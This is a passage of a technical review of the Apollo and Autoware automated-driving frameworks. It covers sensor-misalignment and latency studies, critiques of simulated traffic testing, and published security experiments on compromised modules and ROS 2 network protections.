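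FADE searches for the fault sizes that cause the most violations, so the figure of 95 doesn't mean that a slightly misaligned LiDAR would cause violations in 95% of drives. The paper's main text gives no fault sizes in degrees or metres. In the same study, misalignments defined by an earlier benchmark caused 52.5 violations per 100 scenarios, compared with 95.9 for FADE's own combination of turned and shifted sensors. An integrator can reasonably conclude that the LiDAR's alignment deserves the most attention, but can't derive a maximum permissible error from these results.

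The team then recreated some of the failures with a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0 EDU, using cardboard boxes in place of cars and people. For each fault, it selected ten simulated failures at random and repeated the selection five times. On average, 82% of the failures with a turned LiDAR and 80% of those with a shifted LiDAR happened again on the real vehicle. This is good evidence that the simulated failures were realistic, but it doesn't show how often a misaligned vehicle would fail, because the team chose only drives that had already failed in simulation.

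### Tests of perception models alone

Other researchers have tested perception models without a planner or brakes. They usually report the size of the error, which makes their results easier to compare with a real sensor's alignment.

In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj and colleagues compared four published detectors that combine LiDAR and camera data. They turned the LiDAR by three degrees in one test and the camera by three degrees the opposite way in another. The angle between the sensors was the same in both tests, but detection became much worse only when the LiDAR was turned. This agrees with the Apollo results.

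A model can tolerate small camera errors well. In *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector kept 96.7% of its normal score after a camera rotation of 0.5 degrees, and 98.1% with a module that realigns the data. At two degrees, the module improved the score by 6.5 points. Sensitivity to misalignment varies by model, however. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), misalignment lowered TransFusion's score by less than a percentage point on average, while DETR3D was the most sensitive.

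*Learned Fusion* (2023) states that calibration-based detectors are designed for calibration accurate to about one centimetre and less than one degree. Its model learns to match the two sensors without calibration values, and lost only 1.6 points when the researchers added random rotations of up to 15 degrees in both training and testing.

None of these four studies ran Apollo or Autoware. Their scores are also averages over many objects, so the errors behind a small drop could include the model placing a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road.

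### Detecting a sensor that has moved

The FlowCalib program checks for a misaligned LiDAR using only the LiDAR's own scans. When the shuttle drives straight ahead, a lamp post in front should appear to come straight towards it. With a yaw error of two degrees, the lamp post also appears to drift sideways by about seven centimetres for every two metres the shuttle travels. The program removes the ground and moving objects from successive scans and estimates how each remaining point has moved. A neural network then uses the pattern of movement to predict whether the LiDAR is misaligned, and around which axis.

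FlowCalib had an overall accuracy of 81.16% on deliberately rotated scans from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. Its accuracy differed greatly between cases.

| LiDAR's actual condition | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Aligned to within 0.4° | 73.8% |
| Misaligned by 0.5° to 1° | 79.7% |
| Misaligned by 1° to 2° | 79.8% |
| Misaligned by 2° to 5° | 90.3% |
| Misaligned in pitch only | 24.7% |

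About 26% of the aligned samples caused a false alarm. If one LiDAR in a hundred were misaligned, only about 3% of the alarms would be genuine. An operator could wait for repeated alarms before acting, but this would help less if the same street caused a false alarm every day.

The program also missed most errors in pitch, the upward or downward tilt of the sensor, because these errors move all the points in a similar way. The researchers used the dataset's labels to remove moving objects, which a shuttle on the road could not do because it has no such labels.

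*Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) presents another detector, which compares LiDAR and camera data. It projects the laser points onto the image and passes the two sets of data through separate neural networks. During training, these networks learn to produce similar features when the sensors are aligned and different ones when they are not. A further network then decides whether the sensors are aligned.

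On KITTI, another public driving dataset, the detector was about 99% accurate and gave no false alarms at the reported precision. Each check took 26.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. But the aligned test cases had errors of at most 0.1 degrees and the rotated ones had errors of at least 0.5 degrees, so the results don't cover the difficult range in between. The detector also missed about 12% of the small and medium errors in the camera's intrinsic calibration.

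A twisted roof rack doesn't change the angle between the camera and the LiDAR, so the camera-LiDAR detector can't detect it, but FlowCalib might. An operator could use both detectors to narrow down the cause. If only the camera-LiDAR detector raises an alarm, the camera has probably moved. If only FlowCalib does, both sensors may have moved together. Alarms from both would suggest that the LiDAR has moved. FlowCalib makes too many mistakes for this to give a mechanic more than a hint, and neither team installed its detector in Apollo or Autoware.

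Correcting a miscalibration automatically is riskier than only detecting it. Many programs adjust the LiDAR data to match the camera. If the camera was the sensor that moved, the two will then agree but both be wrong. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested a correction that increased errors of 1.25 degrees to 6.24 or 8.14 degrees, depending on which laser points it used.

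Borer, Tschirner and colleagues (2023) reported better results in *Continuous Online Extrinsic Calibration of Fisheye Camera and LiDAR*. They warn that one or two degrees of error can cause catastrophic failures in perception, although they did not measure this. Their method reduced starting errors of five and ten degrees to less than 0.2 degrees on average, and its confidence measures flagged 99.8% of one-degree errors. However, all the data came from one drive of about 20 minutes. For now, an operator would do better to return the shuttle to the depot for recalibration after an alarm.

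### Calibration among other sensor faults

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, LiDAR and radar faults into those caused by hardware, the environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, or a combination of these. It links calibration faults to the functional safety standard ISO 26262, and fog or rain to ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. The integrator has to analyse a misaligned LiDAR and fog differently, even though either can hide the same pedestrian.

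The team also released 94 small programs that add faults to recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDARs and 26 for radars. Each program has four levels of severity and labels every faulty frame in its output. An integrator could apply them to recordings from the shuttle's route to see which faults the shuttle's perception module can handle. Possenti and colleagues show examples of the faults but did not run driving tests.

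Their scheme covers only the stages before the driving framework's neural networks, so it doesn't address delays from a slow detector. Such a delay can look just like sensor misalignment. A shuttle taking a bend of 12-metre radius at 15 km/h turns about 20 degrees a second. If the software treats a 50-millisecond-old scan as current, everything in it appears about one degree out of place.

### When detection is slower than the LiDAR

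*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured how long Apollo 7.0 and an older version of Autoware take to detect obstacles in LiDAR scans. Apollo could process 8.5 scans a second and Autoware 7.8, both below the frameworks' default LiDAR rate of ten scans a second.

At the default rate, a new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds, but Apollo takes about 118 milliseconds to process each one. If Apollo queued every scan, 600 would arrive in the first minute and it would finish only about 510, so the newest scan would wait more than ten seconds.

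Apollo avoids a growing backlog by taking only the newest scan each time it finishes one. If it starts on the first scan immediately, the second waits 18 milliseconds, the third 35, and so on. By the time Apollo finishes the sixth scan, the seventh and eighth have both arrived, so it skips the seventh. In the long run it skips about 15% of the scans. The same calculation gives 22% for Autoware.

Skipping scans limits the delay but doesn't remove it. With waiting time included, a result can be more than 200 milliseconds old when it reaches the next module. That module has to use it until another arrives, by which time the information is, at worst, about a third of a second old. In that time, the shuttle travels 1.4 metres at 15 km/h and a car travels 4.7 metres at 50 km/h. The prediction module can partly compensate if it has the time of the LiDAR scan.

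The measured losses were quite different from these estimates. Apollo dropped 52.7% of its scans, but the researchers fed it recordings from nuScenes, whose LiDAR runs at 20 scans a second. Autoware dropped only 6.8%. The figure of 7.8 scans a second comes from the average time a scan takes to pass through Autoware's whole detection process, 128 milliseconds. If one step can begin a new scan while a later step finishes the old one, Autoware can handle more than that. This would explain the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it. Pham and colleagues also found no general rule in Autoware for dropping late scans, although they modelled Autoware like Apollo.

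The researchers also simulated the queues and found that scans would pile up even if Apollo could process 10.5 a second. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem because it assumed that processing times vary widely, whereas at least 70% of Apollo's measured times were within 20 milliseconds of the median.

### Effects on prediction and planning

Detection takes longer when there are more objects to detect, so the delay tends to be worst in crowded places. Pham and colleagues tested two detection models of the types used in Apollo and Autoware, outside the frameworks. Adding obstacles to the scans slowed the Autoware type by 11.5 milliseconds on average but had almost no effect on the Apollo type, which was more sensitive to stray laser points.

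The researchers then estimated which scans a vehicle would have dropped and removed them from the input of Trajectron++, a separate research model that predicts movement. With the Apollo-type detector, the predicted paths changed by up to 0.24 metres on average and 0.34 metres at the end point. With the Autoware type, the average change was at most 0.06 metres. The effect was small partly because the model never lost more than two scans in a row. Most of the cars in the data were also stationary, and a missing scan matters little for a stationary car.

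In a test of the whole Autoware system in the AWSIM simulator, a car took 30 seconds to drive 60 metres and change lanes. When the researchers added four vehicles to the next lane, the share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. The car stopped and never completed the lane change, even when the lane was clear enough.

The researchers attribute this to a chain of failures that starts when Autoware's tracking function drops an object it hasn't detected for over a second. When the object reappears, it has no history, so the prediction is poor and the planner has to keep starting again. This is plausible, but at ten scans a second, an object would have to be missing from about ten scans in a row, far more than in the prediction test. The four extra vehicles also made the traffic harder to handle. The researchers could have separated the two effects by slowing down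 detection without adding vehicles to the original scenario.

Stale data can also affect localization. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), deliberately delayed scans led a simulated Autoware car to hit a kerb.

### Message delays and the choice of computer

Middleware adds its own delay between modules. The comparison by Jung and colleagues gives average times in microseconds (thousandths of a millisecond) for several kinds of message.

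| Message | DDS, used by Autoware | Cyber RT, used by Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary module | 153 | 0.11 |
| From a high-frequency module | 139 | 0.05 |
| From a normal sensor | 11,126 | 0.27 |
| From a high-end sensor | 38,075 | 1.72 |

In Autoware, only the large sensor messages cause a noticeable delay. Once the detector has reduced a scan to a list of objects, sending the list takes a fraction of a millisecond. Sending a scan from a normal sensor takes 11 milliseconds, compared with 128 for detection, so a faster detector would help more than faster middleware. With a high-end sensor, both are worth speeding up.

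*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) attributes much of the delay in ROS 2 to converting and copying data. *Performance evaluation of a ROS2 based Automated Driving System* (2024) similarly found that, in a test car that did not use Autoware, the delay depended mainly on the size of the data packets and the number of programs, and that much of it arose before the sender transmitted anything.

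All these times depend on the computer. Pham and colleagues used a 16-core processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Apollo could keep up with ten scans a second on a computer that cut its detection time by about 15%, but would skip more than half of them on one that doubled it. Jung and colleagues used an eight-core desktop processor, and a shuttle's onboard computer could easily be slower than either.

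Software settings can greatly change processing time on the same computer. In ROS 2, the executor decides which waiting task runs next. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) ran a simulated version of Autoware's workload on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The standard executor took 2.6 times as long as a modified one to get from the LiDAR data to the collision check. In a later test with the same benchmark, *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) found that the standard executor stayed within 100 milliseconds, while modified versions never took more than 25. The benchmark only imitates Autoware's tasks, so these times don't show that the real detector is fast enough. Variable processor speeds can also add delay, according to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026).

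An integrator therefore needs to measure the delay on the shuttle's own computer, preferably at the busiest stop on the route. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists CARET and Autoware_Perf as tools for this. Another tool, TILDE, tracks the age of the data and detects missed deadlines while the system runs. Counting messages is not enough. *Work-in-Progress* (2025) explains that some Autoware modules publish at fixed intervals whether or not new data has arrived. The planner could receive ten messages a second, exactly on time, that all contain an outdated position for the pedestrian.

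## What simulated driving tests find under default settings

A shuttle with aligned sensors and a fast computer can still pull out in front of a bus. Researchers look for bad decisions like this safely by running Apollo and Autoware in simulated traffic, mostly with the default settings. They have found many collisions and broken traffic rules, but it is often unclear how many of these are relevant to a real vehicle.

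### How a simulated test works

A test starts with a scenario, which for the shuttle might be a T-junction with a bus approaching from the left and a parked van just after the turn. The simulator tracks the true position and speed of everything in the scene. Many times a second, it sends the framework either simulated sensor data or a list of objects, and the framework returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then calculates where the shuttle and the bus will be a moment later. This repeats until the shuttle arrives, time runs out or an oracle flags a violation. The simplest oracles flag only collisions, while others also check whether the vehicle runs a red light, crosses a solid line or stops for no reason.

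Most researchers also search for harder scenarios. After each test, a program scores how close the shuttle came to a violation, keeps the most dangerous scenarios and alters them, for example by starting the bus five metres nearer. This resembles ConfVE's search for bad settings, but the program changes the traffic instead of the settings.

### What perfect object data leaves out

Most testing tools skip perception because of the delay between the simulator and the driving software, according to *DriveTester* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2024). These tools instead send the framework the exact position, size and speed of every object. The simulated vehicle therefore never fails to detect a pedestrian, and its planner never receives the misplaced or outdated positions that a misaligned LiDAR or a slow detector would produce.

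If the shuttle hits a bus despite receiving perfect data, the detector can't be the cause, so the crash is stronger evidence of a fault in the later modules. But passing a test with perfect data covers only part of the framework, and the complete system will probably fail in additional ways.

Some researchers do leave perception on. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports critical and even fatal failures in Apollo. Testers must then find out which module caused a collision. The tool in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses the simulator's perfect information to replace one module's output with the correct answer, then repeats the drive. If the collision disappears when the tool corrects perception but not when it corrects control, perception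 was probably responsible. The tool identified the right module every time in a set of real bugs and narrowed over 98% of cases to the correct message within 20 minutes.

### Breaking traffic laws

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) turned Chinese traffic regulations into formulas that a computer can check, because a car can run every red light and still arrive without a collision.

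At a yellow light, for example, the regulations let a vehicle continue if it has already crossed the stop line. In the LawBreaker formula, a car at the line has to be moving within two time steps, and a car up to 3.5 metres short of the line has to slow almost to a standstill within three. The researchers chose these numbers themselves because the law doesn't give any, and the numbers don't suit every speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop in 3.5 metres, but the formula treats it as breaking the law if it continues.

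The LawBreaker tool measures how close each drive came to breaking a formula, then alters the scenarios that came closest. Tests of 24 rules on Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, using perfect object data, found violations of 14. These 14 rules come from eight articles of the regulations, because separate clauses count as separate rules.

| Result | Apollo 5.0 | Apollo 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules broken, out of 24 | 12 | 14 |
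| Test cases with an accident | 77 | 96 |
| Ways of breaking the law at a T-junction, out of 82 | 23.5 | 25 |
| Ways of breaking the law while overtaking, out of 82 | 16.25 | 25 |
| Ways of breaking the law at an intersection, out of 82 | 24.5 | 23.5 |

The last three rows are averages over four runs. Apollo 6.0 did worse on most measures, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a deep learning model that made its driving more aggressive. Their explanation is plausible, especially since the largest gap is in overtaking, but they did not test it by removing the model.

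Chance could easily explain the difference in accidents between the two versions, since each drove about 5,000 test cases and the accident rates are roughly 1.5% and 1.9%. The paper describes the 173 accidents as consequences of breaking the law, but its table only shows that an accident and a violation happened in the same drive. Violations of two signalling rules, for example, may have had nothing to do with the accidents listed alongside them.

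Some of the individual failures are more convincing. In one, Apollo reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated and then crossed on red. Nobody was hit, so a test that checked only for collisions would have passed it.

### Ordinary drives that Apollo handled badly

*LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents LEADE, a tool that builds simulated tests from accident-free videos recorded from cars in San Francisco. The AI model GPT-4 describes what each road user did and writes a simulated version of the scene. LEADE then varies the other road users' types, positions and speeds, looking for drives in which Apollo behaves very differently from the human driver. The other road users keep the same general behaviour, so a car that turned left in the video also turns left in the test.

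The researchers tested Apollo 7.0 with perception on. They generated ten scenarios from each of 100 videos and repeated the experiment five times. An average of 167 of the 1,000 scenarios (range 155 to 176) exposed a safety violation, excluding violations caused by other road users' illegal moves. A table in the same paper gives an average of 143 and a minimum of 105, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

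The violations fell into ten types. In one example, the human driver waited for two oncoming cars before turning left. Apollo waited only for the first, then misjudged the second car's distance and speed and hit it. In another type, Apollo treated two slow cars as stationary. ROCAS, from a different team using a different method, traced similar collisions in the same version of Apollo to a speed threshold.

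The argument for LEADE, that Apollo should cope with any situation an ordinary driver handled safely, is reasonable, but the simulated situations were not identical to the ones drivers had handled. GPT-4 extracted the road users' relative positions correctly only 86.1% of the time. The search then changed the distances and speeds, which could, for example, shorten the gap for a left turn from six seconds to three and make an easy turn impossible.

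### Crossings and merges with only three vehicles

Apollo also failed in much simpler traffic. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo 8.0, Autoware Universe 1.0 and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. Each test had at most three vehicles: the car under test, a car arriving on the other road and a vehicle ahead that limited the space after the junction. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing at a yield sign or traffic lights.

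The team used each autopilot's acceleration and braking to calculate where to place the vehicles. For example, by the study's figures, Apollo needs about 5.4 seconds to cross a 24-metre-wide junction from a standstill at a yield sign. A car on the other road travelling at the 80 km/h limit covers about 120 metres in that time, so it must be at least that far away for Apollo to cross safely. Apollo leaves the junction at about 33 km/h and then needs about 15 metres to stop behind the vehicle ahead. The researchers concentrated their tests around distances like these, where the right decision changes from waiting to going.

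Apollo's decisions near this boundary could be strange. In one set of merging tests, where the researchers changed only the distance to the vehicle ahead, Apollo started from a standstill while the arriving car was 90 metres away.

| Distance to the vehicle ahead | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| 0 m | Waited |
| 5 to 30 m | Merged safely |
| 35 to 85 m | Waited |
| 90 to 320 m | Pulled out and hit the arriving car |

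Apollo was therefore both over-cautious and unsafe, depending on the space available. The safe merges at short distances may have been possible because the arriving car probably had to slow down for the vehicle ahead, which gave Apollo more time. Apollo could still have avoided the collisions by waiting, as it did when the vehicle ahead was 85 metres away.

Over-cautious driving is usually the lesser problem. One example among the four autopilots was staying behind a stationary vehicle when the next lane was clear. A shuttle that does this will hold up traffic but won't hit anyone. Passengers may dislike it, though, and other drivers may take risks to get past.

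According to the study, a test at high speed also can't replace one at a lower speed. Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 72 km/h, and it covers the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 54 km/h. If it starts braking at 54 km/h, it needs 31.7 metres, because the braking force takes time to build up. Autoware also needs more distance to stop from a given speed if it isn't already braking. An integrator who tests the shuttle only at its top speed could therefore miss a collision at a lower one.

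### Results from 2025 and 2026

A recent study may test an old version of the software. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, November 2025) used Apollo 7.0, which was already out in December 2021 according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*. It connected Apollo to the CARLA simulator and ran it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes with hazards such as vehicles merging or blocking the lane. A route succeeds only if the car finishes in time and without any violation.

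Apollo succeeded on 12.73% of the routes, or about 28 of 220. Three learned systems did about equally badly.

| System | Success without Argus | Success with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 7.0 | 12.73% | 36.81% |
| TCP | 14.55% | 32.73% |
| UniAD | 14.09% | 39.55% |
| VAD | 17.27% | 39.09% |

Argus is a safety monitor that predicts where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds. Argus takes control if it repeatedly predicts a collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car has stopped for no good reason. It then plans a way round any obstacle and sets the speed with a simple car-following model. It returns control once the original system has produced a series of safe plans.

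Argus nearly tripled Apollo's success rate, but Apollo still failed on almost two thirds of the routes. On a second benchmark of 20 long routes, Apollo completed none with or without Argus, though Argus raised the average distance covered from 2.12% of a route to 4.52%. The improvement may not carry over to a real shuttle, because the car-following model uses a braking value of 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can achieve on dry asphalt.

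Apollo's planner may not be to blame for the low scores. Cheng and colleagues had reported a year earlier that CARLA lacked a stable connection to Apollo. If the connection delivers messages late, Apollo will drive badly even with a good planner. The learned systems had also trained on Bench2Drive data, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, tested the newer Apollo 8.0 and Autoware 0.49.0. Each test put 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car. The method spreads their starting positions widely across the map, then moves them towards arrangements that look dangerous. During the drive, these road users adjust their movements to make a collision more likely.

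The study counts four violations: colliding with another vehicle, crossing a solid line, running a red light, and standing still for more than 15 seconds when there is a way forward. The table gives the share of tests with at least one violation. Traffic Manager is the basic driving program that comes with CARLA.

| CARLA map | Apollo 8.0 | Autoware 0.49.0 | Traffic Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 23.1% | 28.7% | 28.6% |
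| Motorway | 18.3% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Countryside | 30.1% | 37.2% | 37.9% |
| City | 19.8% | 27.6% | 29.5% |

Autoware did worse than Apollo on every map and about as badly as Traffic Manager. A complete driving framework would normally do better than a simple traffic program. The researchers suggest that Autoware may fail to detect stationary or slow vehicles, a problem others had already reported when Autoware runs with CARLA. The connection to the simulator could therefore explain some of the difference from Apollo.

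One Apollo example is especially relevant to a campus shuttle. Two pedestrians were still crossing when the light turned green, and Apollo accelerated towards one of them. It was a near miss, which isn't among the study's four types of violation.

Version 0.49.0 is older than Autoware 2.0, and the paper doesn't mention the Diffusion Planner, so an integrator who switches to the learned planner can't rely on these results.

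### Deciding who was at fault

A collision in a test doesn't always reveal a bug. ConfVE's filter for side and rear impacts rejected 196 of 278 collisions, leaving 82.

Liang and colleagues count any collision with another vehicle as a violation. In one of their examples, a cyclist accelerates into Apollo's lane and Apollo hits the cyclist. In another, Apollo brakes sharply for a cyclist who suddenly merges, but still collides. The paper doesn't establish that any driver could have avoided these collisions, though a better one might have done so by leaving more room. The violation rates of 18% to 37% therefore combine framework errors with collisions that may have been unavoidable.

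A simple rule can also assign fault to the wrong vehicle. Li and colleagues hold a car responsible if its front end hits another vehicle. This works for most rear-end collisions, but it would make a shuttle responsible for hitting a cyclist who swerved in front of it.

DoppelTest, a testing tool from 2023, avoids some of these arguments by having several copies of Apollo drive in the same scenario. When two of them collide, Apollo was driving both cars, so the testers can't blame a badly programmed car that ignored the traffic around it.

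However, a scenario can still start with two cars too close together to avoid a collision. *CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second condition. Besides being controlled by the framework under test, each vehicle must have a safe course of action available at the start. In the yield-sign example, Apollo can always avoid a collision by waiting, so pulling out and hitting the arriving car is an avoidable mistake. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) applies the same approach to learned systems.

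This is probably the strongest evidence of a defect that a simulated collision can provide. However, traffic made up entirely of Apollo cars contains no impatient drivers, and Apollo cannot control a pedestrian or a cyclist. The calculation of a safe option also depends on correct braking limits. For a campus shuttle, CCTest covers junctions well but leaves out much of the daily risk, because these shuttles meet more pedestrians than other automated vehicles do.

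### Repeated findings, chance and simulator faults

Automated searches tend to find the same weakness repeatedly. LEADE's 167 violations fell into ten types, and the number of types is a better guide to how much repair work Apollo needs. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that favours violations that arise in new ways. A collision while accelerating and one while braking can count separately, even if the cars end up in the same place. The tool found an average of 98.4 distinct violations in Apollo, compared with 42.4 for the best of three other methods, including DoppelTest.

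The figures of 10 and 98.4 are not comparable because each team used its own definition of "distinct". Like ConfVE's total, neither is a count of faults in the code.

Chance also affects test results, because Apollo and Autoware run many tasks in parallel and small differences in timing can change a drive. Li and colleagues made their tests repeatable by forcing Autoware's modules to run in a strict order and turning off Apollo's multithreading option. A developer can then replay a failure exactly, but the tested software no longer behaves quite like the software in a vehicle. Sun and colleagues did not control the timing and instead repeated each reported problem at least three times. This removes most one-off failures, but it could also discard a real bug that appears in one drive out of ten.

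The simulator itself may cause a violation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that delays between LGSVL and Apollo could explain some of their findings, and that they could not rule out simulator faults. LGSVL's developers stopped supporting it in 2022, but Tang and colleagues still used it in 2025. Apollo's own simulator is an alternative, but Cheng and colleagues found that it lacks a realistic model of how a vehicle moves and sometimes produces unstable motion. Reproducing a collision in a second simulator would make the finding more credible, but none of these teams reports doing so for its main results.

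Unrealistic traffic is harder to rule out. Liang and colleagues asked 30 experienced drivers to rate how realistically the surrounding vehicles moved in 12 videos. The median rating was neutral or better for every video, but one participant complained that the vehicles were constantly changing lanes. One version of the method also rewards other road users for getting closer to the test car, which real drivers generally try to avoid.

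### Why a violation count is not a crash rate

Tests of the same version of a framework can produce very different totals. Cheng and colleagues ran five search methods on Apollo for two hours each in two situations.

| Search method | Violations while turning left | Violations while crossing a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44 | 40 |
| AVFuzzer | 48 | 54 |
| BehAVExplor | 55 | 69 |
| SAMOTA | 46 | 50 |
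| DriveFuzz | 32 | 30 |

BehAVExplor found violations in Apollo about twice as often as DriveFuzz because its search was more effective, not because Apollo had become more dangerous. The random method also did better than DriveFuzz, which suggests that violations were not hard to find in these situations. The LEADE experiments show the same effect. With the same 100 videos, a random variant found an average of 79 violations and an older tool found 38.

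A crash rate depends on how often each situation occurs on the road and how likely the vehicle is to crash in it. A search deliberately tests situations in different proportions from those on the road. Suppose the shuttle fails in only one arrangement of traffic, which occurs on one trip in 100,000. A search that finds this arrangement early and spends half of its 1,000 tests on small variations of it could produce 500 collisions, even though the shuttle would crash on only one trip in 100,000.

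A low count does not prove safety either, because the search may have missed the dangerous situations or the oracle may not have detected them. To estimate a crash rate, testers would have to choose scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the shuttle's route, use realistic sensor data and run enough tests to observe rare events. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that an automated vehicle would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to validate its safety against that of human drivers.

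The individual failures are still useful to an integrator, who can recreate them with the shuttle's own map, settings and software version. Some will fall outside its operational design domain. A shuttle limited to 15 km/h should not merge onto an 80 km/h road, for instance, but it may well have to turn left across two oncoming cars, pass a slow vehicle or wait for someone who is still crossing after the light turns green.

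## What published security experiments show

A shuttle that copes with ordinary traffic may still fail when someone deliberately interferes with it. Security researchers have studied attackers who control a program inside the vehicle, attackers who can reach its network, and attackers who can only change what is near the road. Controlling a program inside the vehicle gives an attacker the most power but is the hardest to achieve, while anyone can place an object, such as a box, beside the road.

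### A compromised module inside the vehicle

*AVGuardian* (Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2020) examines what an attacker with complete control of one module could do using that module's normal permissions. In both frameworks, modules publish messages, and other modules subscribe to the ones they need. A message can contain dozens of fields, such as a position, a speed or a time, but permissions apply to whole messages. A module allowed to publish a message can therefore change any field in it, and a module allowed to receive the message can read them all.

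Many modules need much less access to data than they have. For example, part of Apollo's satellite-positioning driver only needs to copy the vehicle's position from one message to another, but it can also change the position. It also receives the vehicle's speed, which it never uses.

The researchers wrote a program that follows data through the source code and finds every field that a module ignores or only copies. They ran it on Apollo 5.0, which has 20 modules and about 400,000 lines of code.

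| Excess permission in Apollo 5.0 | Fields with it | All fields of that kind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A module receives a field it never uses | 520 | 749 | 69.4% |
| A module can change a field it only copies | 61 | 203 | 30.1% |

These figures measure how loosely Apollo grants permissions, not how many attacks are possible. Hong and colleagues picked out nine cases with important consequences for safety or privacy. For Autoware, they give no overall count, only examples from four modules, one of which passes on steering and braking commands.

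Baidu's developers thought the excess permissions probably came from their choice of a uniform and generous message format, which was meant to make outside contributions easy. That is a sensible aim for an open project, because somebody writing a new prediction module can find the necessary data without asking Baidu to change the messages. But the format makes the excess permissions part of the design, so an integrator can't remove them by changing a setting.

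The researchers demonstrated three attacks, all starting from a compromised device driver. Two ended in a collision in Baidu's SimControl simulator, which was running on recorded sensor data. In one, Apollo detected the car ahead in the wrong place, and in the other it detected no obstacles. The third attack read the vehicle's identification number, which could help someone trace the owner.

Baidu confirmed that the attacks were valid under the researchers' assumptions. The main assumption, that an attacker has already broken into a hardware driver, is a large one because the team didn't demonstrate such a break-in. The researchers cited memory errors that Apollo's developers had already fixed in the driver code, and earlier remote attacks on devices in ordinary cars. The later CodeQL study makes a break-in a little more plausible, since about a third of its Apollo findings were in hardware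 drivers, but it didn't demonstrate one either.

### Limiting what a module can read and change

The AVGuardian defence works in the middleware, so the modules need no changes. Before a message goes out, the middleware blanks any field that the receiving module doesn't use. A compromised positioning driver would no longer receive the vehicle's speed.

Copied fields need a different protection. The module that first produces the position attaches a digital signature, a code that other modules can check but not forge. The driver copies the position and the signature together. When the perception module receives them, the middleware checks that they still match. If the driver has changed the position, the middleware requests the latest value from the original module. The signature also covers the time, so an attacker can't pass off an old position as a new one.

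A mistake in the code analysis could be dangerous if it caused the middleware to blank a field that the planner needs. Hong and colleagues looked for such mistakes by running the modules on four recorded drives and on randomly altered messages, then reading the remaining code by hand. They found none, and the analysis had missed only three excess permissions.

In a server test using recorded driving data, adding signatures increased the average time from a new position estimate to the resulting control command from 110 milliseconds to 118, with a worst case of 138. At 15 km/h the shuttle travels about three centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds, so the average added delay is small. But the test needed signatures for only three fields, and creating them took most of the extra time. A vehicle with more signed fields between the position estimate and the control command would respond more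 slowly.

The check for old messages was less precise. With the time limit set to catch 99% of repeated messages, it also rejected up to 5.5% of genuine ones in the hardest test. It made no mistakes against the attack that misplaced the car ahead, because that attack worked only with positions several seconds old.

The defence can't stop a compromised module from misusing fields it legitimately needs to change. A compromised perception module, for example, could still leave out a pedestrian, since its function is to report them. The team analysed Apollo 5.0, which uses Cyber RT, but built its defence into ROS, so the overhead on a current Apollo vehicle could be quite different.

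### Access to the vehicle's network

An attacker who can't take over a module may be able to join the network as a new participant, because ROS 2's protections are off by default. Such a participant can publish messages and, according to *LLMSec-AV*, may also call other programs' services or modify parameters. A receiving program checks that a message has the right format, but this doesn't guarantee that its values make sense.

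The optional protections include authentication, encryption, and access control, which limits what each participant may do. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), an overview of the system, the encryption also stops outsiders from resending recorded messages. Authentication should keep out a laptop that someone plugs into the shuttle's network, and access control should stop the passenger display from sending brake commands if an attacker takes it over.

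These permissions apply to topics, the named channels that carry messages, and not to individual message fields, so turning them on would not remove the excess permissions that Hong and colleagues found. In their experiment, they assumed that the equivalent protections for the older ROS were already working.

ROS 2's security tools also have design flaws. Deng and colleagues found three in 2022, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots. One lets a program keep its access after the owner has revoked its certificate, the file that proves its identity. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) describes a similar problem with permissions. When an owner changes them, the tools only replace the old files with new ones, and an attacker may still be able to use an out-of-date file. For example, a mechanic's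 laptop might still have access to the shuttle after the owner has withdrawn it.

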